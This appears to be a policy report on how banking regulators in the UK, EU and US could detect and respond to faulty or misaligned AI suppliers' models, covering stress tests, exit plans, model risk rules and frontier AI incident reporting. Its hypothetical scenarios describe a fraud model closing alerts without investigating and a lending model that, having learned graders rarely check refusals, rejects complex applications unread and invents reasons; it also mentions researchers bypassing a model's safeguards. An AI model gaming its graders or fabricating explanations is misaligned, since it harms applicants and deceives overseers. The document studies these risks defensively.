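The banks and their suppliers pass if the update causes no more than 20,000 extra wrong closures in total and staff reopen at least 90% of these within ten days of the alarm.

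| Result | Each bank checks alone | Banks pool their checks |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the old version is back | 14 days | 4 days |
| Alerts the bad version handles | 2.8 million | 800,000 |
| Extra wrong closures | 56,000 | 16,000 |
| Cases for staff to review | 84,000 | 24,000 |
| Time needed for the review | 7 days | 2 days |
| Outcome | Fail | Pass |

In both cases the banks could finish the review within the ten days, even though they can't start it until the old version is back. The outcomes differ because one group notices the problem sooner. A test that measured only the time from the alarm to the return of the old version would score both groups at three days.

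The pass mark of 20,000 is arbitrary, and the regulators would have to choose a figure that reflected the harm. If one wrongly closed alert in ten were a real fraud worth £1,000, the slower group would lose an extra £5.6 million, which twenty large banks could easily absorb. A severe version would need something worse, such as criminals discovering the weakness during the holiday and sending ten times as many payments of the kind the model lets through. Newspapers might then report that fraud checks had failed across the industry.

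The organisers could also rule out a return to the old version by announcing that it has the same fault or is no longer available. Each bank would then have to decide whether to keep using a model it knows is faulty. A bank whose 30 investigators can check 600 of its 10,000 daily alerts by hand would leave 9,400 unexamined each day if it switched the model off. It might do better to keep the model running and have staff review the largest payments. Managers should probably find this out in an exercise rather than during a real incident.

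The organisers can run the test without releasing a faulty model. They can take past alerts whose correct outcome is known, alter some of the model's decisions, and send them to the banks' teams in a copy of their normal systems. Because people plant the mistakes, it doesn't matter that models can often recognise a test. The exercise measures whether the banks and their suppliers would catch the fault, not how likely the model is to develop one. This fits the rule that scenario tests should assume the disruption has happened.

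The main drawback is the time it takes. An outage drill can take an afternoon, but this one has to run for days or weeks because part of what it measures is how long detection takes. Not every bank has to take part. Five banks pooling their checks would have 500 a day and would detect the change in just over two days.

The regulators could ask the cloud company to run this scenario and encourage its banking customers to join in. They would also want the developer to take part, since only the developer can explain what changed in the new version. Unless the Treasury has designated the developer, the cloud company would have to persuade it to attend.

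## Exit plans when the model provider is the problem

If a supplier can't or won't fix a faulty model, a bank can still stop using it. This depends less on other people than most remedies do, because it doesn't require the developer to admit a fault or the Treasury to have designated the supplier a critical third party. UK and EU rules already call for banks to have exit plans for leaving a supplier by moving to another, bringing the work in house or doing without. But these plans are mostly written for a supplier that has collapsed or withdrawn its service, whereas a misbehaving model keeps answering requests.

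### What the rules require

In the UK, Requirement 8 obliges a critical third party to prepare for the termination of any systemic service, "for any reason". It must have arrangements to end the service in an orderly and timely way, to support any transfer to another supplier or to the bank itself, and to return each firm's data and other assets. The Bank of England and its fellow regulators say a service might end because of, for example, a change of control, a reorganisation, insolvency, legal or political trouble, or an incident from which the supplier can't recover.

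The regulators' list doesn't mention a customer who leaves because the service behaves badly, though "for any reason" seems broad enough to cover it. A supplier might argue that one bank leaving isn't termination if the service continues for everyone else. But the regulators also tell suppliers not to create undue barriers that discourage termination or transfer, which would make little sense if only the supplier could end the service.

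The supplier should share its termination plans with the banks and give them reasonable support during a transitional period. Its self-assessment should include evidence that it can keep the service going throughout. A bank leaving a payments system wants that continuity. But if a bank is leaving a model because the model closes fraud alerts without investigating them, it would rather use an earlier version during the transition than keep the current one. Requirement 8 doesn't clearly oblige the supplier to provide an earlier version.

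The supplier doesn't normally have to hand over the model either. The regulators say in their guidance that it needn't transfer or license its intellectual property beyond what is necessary for an orderly termination and transition. A bank's own records are most of what it needs to start again elsewhere after leaving a cloud database. If it leaves a model, it can take its instructions and its past requests and answers, but the developer keeps the model whose behaviour the bank was paying for. A bank might argue that it needs a few more months' use of an old version to leave in an orderly way, but it would have a harder time claiming a permanent copy, even if it had paid to adapt the model using its own data.

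Requirement 8 is meant to support banks' own exit plans, not replace them. In its 2021 guidance on outsourcing, the Prudential Regulation Authority asks banks to plan separately for a "stressed exit", for example after a supplier fails or becomes insolvent, and for a planned exit for commercial, performance or strategic reasons. A misbehaving model doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the bank would be leaving over performance, but the harm may be growing too quickly for the slower timetable of a planned exit.

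The EU's exit rules fit the problem better. Article 28 of DORA requires a bank to have an exit strategy for every technology service that supports a critical or important function, and the strategy must take account of a possible decline in the service's quality. The bank must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming its service to clients. It must also test the plan and identify alternatives. A Frankfurt bank whose fraud model gets worse may have no incident to report but still need a plan to stop using it. However, DORA requires the contract to include a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running, which again assumes that the service is worth having.

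### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, a US government order unexpectedly tested exit plans. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cybersecurity partners on 9 June. At 10:21 pm London time on Friday 12 June, it received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

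The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models kept running.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disagreed with the order, arguing that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. Fortune (2026) suggested that the real motive might have been the Trump administration's hostility to the company. A bank that studied the supplier's servers could hardly have foreseen either reason for the order.

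The British government asked for an exemption, but the US government told it there was "zero chance", according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026). On 26 June the US government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored its own services the next day. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable access on those platforms.

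Fortune counted many of Europe's largest companies among the customers affected. European and Asian businesses could still use Anthropic's older models, so UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* overstated the damage when it described them as locked out of their AI infrastructure for 19 days. Few firms can have moved important work to a model that had been available for three days. CXM (2026) quoted the British MP Alistair Carns complaining that companies had been testing the model and hospitals piloting it, which also suggests that most users did not yet depend on it.

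Finding an equally advanced replacement might have been harder. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A bank whose exit plan was to switch from one American developer's best model to another's could have found both unavailable for similar reasons.

Requirement 8 didn't yet bind any supplier, and might not have helped much if it had. The regulators list political and regulatory trouble among the reasons a service might end, but a supplier can't offer a transitional period if its government has ordered it to stop at once. Nadia Kadhim of Aithos, a European AI research organisation, said in CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* that hospitals, energy providers and banks could lose necessary services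 this way without proper notice or a right of appeal.

### Losing a model and choosing to leave it

The suspension tested whether customers could manage without a model. It didn't test whether they would have chosen to give it up.

| | Fable 5 suspended | A model skips fraud investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out | The supplier announced it the same day | Staff have to reopen closed cases |
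| Deciding to stop | The US government decided | Managers can put it off |
| Using an older model | Older Claude models were still available | An older version may have the same fault |
| Past decisions | No new reason to doubt them | Staff may have to recheck months of them |

Fable 5 also had a behavioural problem that week. Goldman (2026) reported that Anthropic had secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research and had withdrawn the policy by the day after the launch. Few banks would have noticed, since they don't usually do AI research. But the episode shows that a developer can deliberately restrict a model without telling customers while keeping it online, which would not trigger an exit plan that starts when access is lost.

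Fable 5 behaved slightly differently when it returned after the suspension. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Fable 5 now passed blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8 and notified the user. A bank that had tested its software on Fable 5 in June would have needed to test it again in July, even though the model's name had not changed.

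### Leaving a model that still answers

Someone at the bank first has to decide that the model is misbehaving. The supplier may blame the bank's instructions or a change in criminals' methods, and it may be right. The managers who bought the model may be reluctant to act, especially if it has shortened their backlog. The decision should therefore belong to someone who doesn't run the team that uses the model.

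The bank then has to choose when to leave, and it can keep putting this off while the service is running. In the earlier stress scenario, the bad update cost each bank about £20,000 a day in extra fraud. Suppose moving to another model would cost £1 million and the supplier promises a repair within two weeks. Waiting would cost £280,000, so it looks sensible. If the supplier misses its deadline and asks for another two weeks, the calculation is the same. A bank that kept reasoning like this would lose £7.3 million in a year.

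The bank would do better to set a trigger in advance. One simple rule is to leave once its accumulated losses equal the cost of leaving, which here happens on day 50. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after a skier who must decide when to stop renting skis and buy them without knowing how many more days she will ski. If the supplier repairs the model before day 50, the bank has lost less than the move would have cost. If not, the bank has lost £1 million and spends another £1 million on the move. Ignoring the time the move takes, the bank's total cost is never more than twice what it would have been had it known from the start how long the fault would last.

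This rule works only if the bank can measure its losses and they stay fairly steady. It suits a model that has become less accurate. If a model has falsified records, the bank doesn't know what else the model might do, so one confirmed case could be reason enough to take away its power to act.

Next, the bank needs a fallback. The bank in the stress scenario would need 500 investigators to clear its 10,000 daily alerts, but it has 30, who can clear only 600. Simple rules could help, such as closing alerts about small payments to people the customer has paid before. But even if rules could safely close 8,000 alerts, the remaining 2,000 would need 100 investigators. Graham Pottie, an information security manager, told ISMS.online (2026) that a company that has replaced 90% of its helpdesk staff with AI has a significant operational risk. Restoring an older version of the model is quicker, if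 the supplier still offers one without the fault.

Pottie pointed out that tools and agents built for one language model may not work on another. An instruction such as "close the alert if the evidence is weak" may lead one model to close half the alerts and another to close almost none. An agent also has to use the bank's software, so the bank should re-test it with the substitute model in a copy of its systems and check what it does when a record is missing or a tool fails.

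The bank's archive may mislead staff who use it to test a substitute model. If the old model closed an alert about a payment without investigating, the archive may record the payment as harmless. A substitute that correctly identifies it as fraud will then appear to be wrong, and the bank might reject the better model or adjust its instructions until it copies the old one's errors. Before using the archive as a test, staff need to recheck a sample of it.

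The substitute may also share the fault, since different developers' models often fail on the same cases. It may even run on the same model. Pottie warned that suppliers' products can contain AI that their customers don't know about. A bank could therefore cancel its contract with a developer and unknowingly buy an anti-fraud product that runs on that developer's model. The bank should ask which model a substitute uses, then test it for the particular fault that made the bank leave. If the old model skipped investigations, good average accuracy is not enough to show that the new one doesn't.

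Finally, the bank has to correct the decisions the old model made. It needs its past requests, the model's answers and the payment records, and Requirement 8 should help it recover any that a designated supplier holds. But the supplier may not have kept them, so the bank should keep its own copies. Anthropic, for example, keeps customer data for 30 days with Fable 5, so a bank that discovered a fault after three months might not be able to get the early records from the company.

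The bank may also need the departing supplier's help to correct past decisions. The supplier knows when the fault began and may be the only company that can run an earlier version of the model on the affected cases. A bank that ends its contract immediately could lose both that information and access to the earlier version. A better plan would be to stop using the model for new decisions but keep the contract until staff have corrected the old ones.

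### If twenty banks leave at once

One bank's exit mostly affects that bank, but twenty banks leaving at once could hinder each other. If they all switched off the model in the same week, they would have 200,000 alerts a day and enough staff to review 12,000. If each open alert holds up a payment, 940,000 payments would be waiting after five days. Many customers would find this worse than the fault, which would mainly harm a small number of people who lost money to fraud.

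The banks could let the payments through unchecked, but criminals would soon notice. They could also all hire temporary investigators, but thousands of trained people may not be available at short notice.

Computing capacity is probably a smaller problem if the substitute comes from a large general-purpose developer, for which 200,000 alerts a day might be a modest addition. It could be a serious problem for a specialist fraud company that normally serves three banks. Businesses of every kind might also have to leave a model at the same time, as they did in June, and banks would then compete with them for capacity.

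This gives each bank a reason to leave before the others, while a second supplier still has capacity and engineers to spare. A rumour about a model could start a rush even if most banks would prefer to wait for a repair. If the banks all moved to the same second model, they would depend on a single supplier as much as before.

The regulators could reduce the danger by setting the order in which banks leave, starting with those that have the fewest investigators or the largest losses. They could also direct a designated supplier to keep an older version running in the meantime. To plan this, they would need to know in advance which substitute each bank has chosen, because twenty exit plans that each look sensible may all name the same company.

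### Leaving part of the way

A bank can move its highest-value decisions from a faulty model to staff and keep using the model for the rest. Suppose payments above £2,000 account for 500 of its 10,000 daily alerts but half of the money at risk. Its 30 investigators could take over all 500 and still recheck 100 of the model's other decisions. If they did as well as the model had before the update, the bank's extra losses would fall from £20,000 a day to about £10,000. Those losses would then take 100 days, rather than 50, to equal the cost of leaving, which gives the supplier longer to repair the fault and the bank longer to test a substitute.

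Partial exit also causes much less disruption than full exit if twenty banks leave at once, because each can limit the extra work to what its own staff can handle. Anthropic did something similar for its customers when it restored Fable 5 and sent one class of request to a different model. A bank could likewise move one type of fraud alert elsewhere, or let the model recommend closures without carrying them out. But the bank has to know which tasks the fault affects. If a model has skipped investigations into small card payments, the bank can't assume that it investigates large transfers properly.

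Such measures are the best argument for using exit plans to deal with bad behaviour. A bank can use them as soon as it suspects a problem, without proving to a regulator or a supplier that anything is wrong. They also give the bank some bargaining power, because a supplier has more reason to fix a problem quickly if the customer can move its work elsewhere. This applies even to developers that no financial regulator oversees.

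An exit plan works only if the bank has prepared for it. The investigators who recheck 100 alerts a day are also the staff who would take over in an emergency, but the rechecking needs only five people. A bank that cut its team to five could still measure the model's errors well, but it would have hardly anyone to take over. Rotating all 30 investigators through the rechecking would maintain their skills, although finance directors may think 25 of them have too little to do.

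The bank can also design its software so that it isn't tied to one model. It would keep its instructions, test cases and connections to other systems separate from any one developer's product, and send perhaps 5% of alerts to a second model every day. Staff could use those 500 alerts to check that the second model still works and to practise working with it. Alex Szabo, founder of TeakCharge, advised UC Today's readers to plan for a second model in the contract. However, the bank would have to pay two suppliers and might have to give up features that only one of them offers.

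A third possibility is an open-weight model, which a bank can download and run on its own machines, where no government can switch it off remotely. Such a model may be good enough for some work. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. (Anthropic was arguing at the time that the report was unimportant, and finding software flaws is very different from investigating fraud.)

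The bank would need computers ready to run the replacement model. If the model took five minutes over each alert, handling 10,000 alerts a day would require 35 copies running around the clock. Handling only the riskiest 2,000 would require seven copies, which would be cheaper and probably more realistic for a small bank. The bank would also have to test the replacement for the original model's fault, which the replacement's developer may have no obligation to fix.

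## Banks' model risk rules and frontier AI laws

Model risk management rules have long required large banks to test the models they use, including those they buy. Unlike the rules for critical third parties, these rules directly cover the quality of a model's answers. Newer frontier AI laws require developers to look for dangerous behaviour in their most capable models and report some of it to governments. Together, these rules and laws could in principle catch much of what oversight of suppliers misses.

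### Checking a model you can't open

The main UK text is SS1/23, a supervisory statement that the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published in May 2023 and has applied since May 2024. The PRA expects a bank to list its models, rank them by risk, have people who didn't build a model validate it, and restrict any model with known weaknesses. A senior manager is personally accountable for this. The statement's definition of a model includes those that output words, so it can cover a language model that writes a paragraph on why a borrower looks risky. But SS1/23 applies only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements, which leaves out many smaller lenders.

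The US equivalent is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other banking agencies. It describes validation as examining a model's design, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and monitoring it in use. Banks should do the same for models they buy, although the guidance acknowledges that a supplier may withhold its code, data or methods.

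Suppose a bank wants to use a hosted language model to assess loans to companies. It tests the model on old loans, including 40 that went bad, and the model flags 32 of those, or 80%. However, 20 of the 40 borrowers collapsed publicly before the developer finished training the model, so the training data may include reports of those collapses. If the model flagged all 20 of those, it caught only 12 of the other 20, or 60%. The lower figure is the better guide to new loans, whose outcomes can't be in the training data. A bank that knew what was in the training data could exclude the affected cases from its test. Otherwise, it can test only on loans that failed after training ended, and there may be very few.

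The bank also lacks the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers. With the weights, it could keep the exact version it had validated, rerun a disputed decision years later, and let specialists examine the model's internal workings. When a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the Federal Reserve suggests comparing the model with others instead. This is sensible but works less well when leading models make the same mistakes.

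Validation also goes out of date. If a bank's validators need three months to assess a model and the supplier replaces it every two months, they will always be approving a version that is no longer in use. The bank could repeat a shorter set of tests after each change, provided it knew about the change.

Monitoring is slower for lending than for fraud. Customers usually complain about a fraud within weeks, but a borrower may take a year or two to default. The bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so a model can keep rejecting good borrowers indefinitely without those errors showing up in its measured performance.

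Limits on use are the easiest control for an outsider to apply. A bank can cap the size of loan that a model may approve, or require a person to confirm every refusal, without anyone's permission. The Federal Reserve's guidance suggests limits or closer monitoring when a bank has to use a model before validating it fully. But the bank has to know where the model is weak to choose the right limits. A cap on loan size won't help much if the model's problem is with foreign payslips.

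### The American guidance leaves out generative AI

The April guidance replaced the 2011 version, which had shaped how banks around the world manage models. A footnote in the new version excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, on the grounds that both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

The guidance covers a conventional program that gives each payment a fraud score, but not a language model that reads fraud alerts and closes them, although the language model can do more damage and is harder to check. The agencies also withdrew their 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering, so a bank that replaced its old detection program with an AI agent would be adopting a riskier tool that the guidance doesn't cover.

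Even for the models it covers, the guidance isn't enforceable, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if a bank's poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. The guidance defines a model as something that produces "quantitative estimates", and many of the usual checks on such a model make little sense for a program that drafts emails. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the excluded tools are still subject to the general risk management and governance expectations that apply to every bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the guidance in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), where it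 also promised a request for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. But these general expectations don't specify how many cases a bank should test or what it should do when its supplier changes the model. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says bankers have to sort out many of their concerns about AI themselves.

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November, when it published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title refers to ordinary AI, which an executive order had renamed "super intelligence" that autumn. The framework is mainly about generative and agentic AI, and its 16 components include testing, performance monitoring and suppliers. The OCC suggests ranking each use of AI by its consequences, how much authority the bank gives the AI and how closely people supervise it. A simple program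 that can start payments may deserve more attention than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

This sorts models better than the April guidance's exclusion does, and it would rank a model that closes fraud alerts high. But it only tells examiners what they might consider. It doesn't create supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), so a bank that ignored it would break no new rule.

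*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for US state bank regulators has published similar guidance, with questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may choose to use. Those regulators supervise about 79% of American banks. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that a group of attorneys general wants Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach to agentic AI.

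### How well UK firms know the models they buy

The best evidence on whether firms can check their suppliers' models comes from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October. Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated most important. Wraight reported that the most common governance difficulty, which 54% of respondents chose, was applying model risk principles to suppliers' models. Overseeing systems that third parties provide or heavily influence was a difficulty for 49%.

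These answers fit the finding that only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party AI and most relied on suppliers' assurances. Under SS1/23, a bank should satisfy itself that a supplier's model has been validated to the bank's own standard. A bank probably cannot do this for a model it knows little about, unless the supplier's assurances include detailed test results.

Firms' own checks are patchy too. Among those that completed the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Without monitoring, a firm with a good policy could still miss a bad update.

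The regulators received survey responses from 196 firms, 105 of which answered the full set of questions, and presented the results as evidence about those firms rather than the whole industry. Even if the 105 had been a random sample, chance alone could move a figure near 50% by nearly ten points in either direction. The regulators also cautioned against direct comparisons with earlier surveys, because the respondents and the scope had changed.

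Third parties' share of highly important systems had risen from 35% in 2024, but that rise should be interpreted with particular care because the figures count systems, not firms. The ten firms with the most AI reported 43% of all systems, so a few large banks could have shifted the overall share. Firms also rated only 7% of systems as highly important, down from 16%. But the number of highly important systems still grew, so on these figures the number supplied by third parties must have risen by more than half.

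DIGIT also reports that most firms still limit the autonomy of their AI agents. Of those that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents but only 2% had deployed any with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for tasks such as making trades, starting payments or approving customer outcomes. A misaligned model can do less harm if a person has to approve its actions, although that person may get into the habit of approving them.

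Generative AI accounted for 56% of all reported systems. Foundation models, a similar but not identical category, made up 17% of uses in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). If American banks use AI in roughly the same way, more than half of their AI systems now fall outside the April guidance.

### What developers must report

Model risk rules apply to the bank, while frontier AI laws apply to the developer, which has the weights and training data and knows when it has changed the model.

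The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce any systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

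California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and every developer of such a model must report "critical safety incidents". The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

| | EU AI Act, most capable models | California's SB 53 |
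|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer |
| Who receives the report | The Commission's AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services |
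| Deadline | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Does a financial supervisor hear? | Only if the AI Office or the developer passes it on | Only if the state passes it on |

The European definition could cover some failures in finance. If a model let through enough fraud, the losses might amount to serious harm to property, though the Act doesn't say how large they must be. A collapse of payments might count as disruption of critical infrastructure, but the disruption must be "irreversible", and lawyers would dispute whether it was, because banks can usually restore payments. In either case, the developer would have to know that its model was involved, and developers usually depend on the bank to tell them.

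California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out nearly everything that worries a financial supervisor. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyber-attack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Falls in share value don't count as property damage, so a market crash set off by trading models wouldn't by itself qualify.

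Deception is the category closest to misalignment, because a developer may have to report it before anyone has been hurt. But deception counts only if the model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that deceives a bank about its loan files doesn't fall into this category.

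The AI Act's second set of duties, for "high-risk" uses of AI, fits banking much better. These uses include assessing individuals' creditworthiness but expressly exclude detecting financial fraud. The provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days. For systems that banks use in their financial services, that authority is normally the financial supervisor, which is the right body to receive the reports. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

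### A model that refuses loans without reading the file

Suppose a bank with offices in London, Frankfurt and New York uses a Californian developer's language model to process personal loan applications. The model reads the documents, decides whether to approve the loan and writes a reason. The bank judges the model by its speed and the number of defaults among the loans it approves.

During training, the model learned that graders rarely look closely at a polite refusal. It now rejects any application with complicated paperwork without reading it and makes up a plausible reason. Many of the rejected applicants have foreign documents.

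The bank receives 10,000 applications a month, 1,000 of them complicated. A careful reviewer would approve 6,000 of the simple ones, and 180 of those borrowers would default. The reviewer would also approve 600 of the complicated ones, and 30 of those borrowers would default.

| | Careful reviewer | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Loans approved each month | 6,600 | 6,000 |
| Loans that default | 210 | 180 |
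| Default rate | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Good borrowers refused because nobody read the file | 0 | 570 |

The model is faster than the reviewer, and a smaller share of the loans it approves default. A validator who compared its predictions with the results of approved loans would find nothing wrong, because all the harm comes from the loans it refuses.

The problem would be easy to find among the refusals. The model refuses 4,000 applications a month, including 1,000 it hasn't read. If a validator picked ten refusals at random and went through the original documents, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of the ten was an unread application. The bank would need a validator who thinks of checking the refusals, but it wouldn't need access to the model's weights.

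Suppose a bank in London discovers after six months that a supplier's AI model is misbehaving. SS1/23 would have served its purpose, but it doesn't require an incident report. The Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA would find out through the bank's general duty to tell its regulators about serious problems, or by asking. The supplier would have a separate duty to report only if the Treasury had designated it as a critical third party and the supplier judged the disruption serious. The UK has no frontier AI law that would require the developer to tell anyone else.

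In Frankfurt, the bank may not have an incident to report under DORA, because nothing compromised its security. The AI Act's lending duties cover the case better, where they apply. If the bank refuses mainly people of particular ethnic origins, the refusals may breach EU anti-discrimination law. That would make them a serious incident, normally reported to the financial supervisor. Refusing self-employed people of every background might not count as one. The developer might also have to tell the AI Office, once the bank had persuaded the developer that the model caused the refusals.

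In New York, the model is outside the April guidance because it is generative. An OCC examiner using the November framework might ask how the bank tests refusals. Ordinary lending law may do more, since American lenders must give rejected applicants the specific reasons, and an applicant given an invented reason can complain. In California, the Office of Emergency Services would receive no report, because the case falls far short of the definition in SB 53.

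Several authorities might therefore learn something, but each would see only a small part. The developer may have noticed during training that the model skipped work when its graders weren't looking. It might describe this in the safety documents it gives the AI Office, where it would look like a technical detail about training. The bank's supervisor would learn about the refused loans, perhaps without knowing that the developer had seen anything similar. Other banks using the same model might hear nothing. A supervisor with both pieces of information could ask every bank using the model to spend an afternoon checking ten refusals.

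### Joining up the reports

New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI law due to take effect on 1 January 2027, connects the two kinds of authority in an unusually direct way. It sets up an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. Developers will have to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. But the Act defines an incident much as California's law does, so the department still wouldn't receive a report about the misaligned lending model.

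Most plans to share incident reports would make them easier to file and compare, but would not oblige a bank to report something that no law defines as an incident. In November 2025, for example, the European Commission proposed a single entry point through which firms could file incident reports under DORA, cybersecurity law and data-protection law. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had already published a common format for reports of operational incidents, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had published one for AI incidents.

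If every incident report form had fields for the AI model involved, its version and who hosted it, an authority could still search the incidents that banks do report for other cases involving the same model. Banks would need to have recorded these details, but adding them to each report would take little extra work.

A broader duty to report bad outputs would be much more burdensome. Language models make mistakes every day, and a bank that had to report each one would overwhelm its supervisor with trivial cases. One incident in the lending example might already require separate reports to a financial supervisor, an AI authority and a data-protection authority, with different deadlines and definitions. Banks and developers could fairly object to adding a fourth. A shared report would meet much of that objection if it replaced the others, but would add to the burden if it didn't.

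Financial supervisors could also ask AI security institutes what they know. The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after release, and might have seen a model skip work or hide its actions. It could warn the Bank of England without sharing trade secrets, for example by saying that a certain model tends to invent reasons when nobody checks them. The Bank could then ask lenders to test for that, which would avoid much duplicated work.

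Developers might object that they let the institute test their models voluntarily, and would be less open if its findings could lead to an order from a financial regulator. This is a legitimate concern, because without access the institute would have no findings to share. One compromise would be to share only findings that affect how customers should use a model, and to give the developer a few days to warn customers first. A bank could still pull ten refused applications and read the documents without knowing how the institute found the problem.
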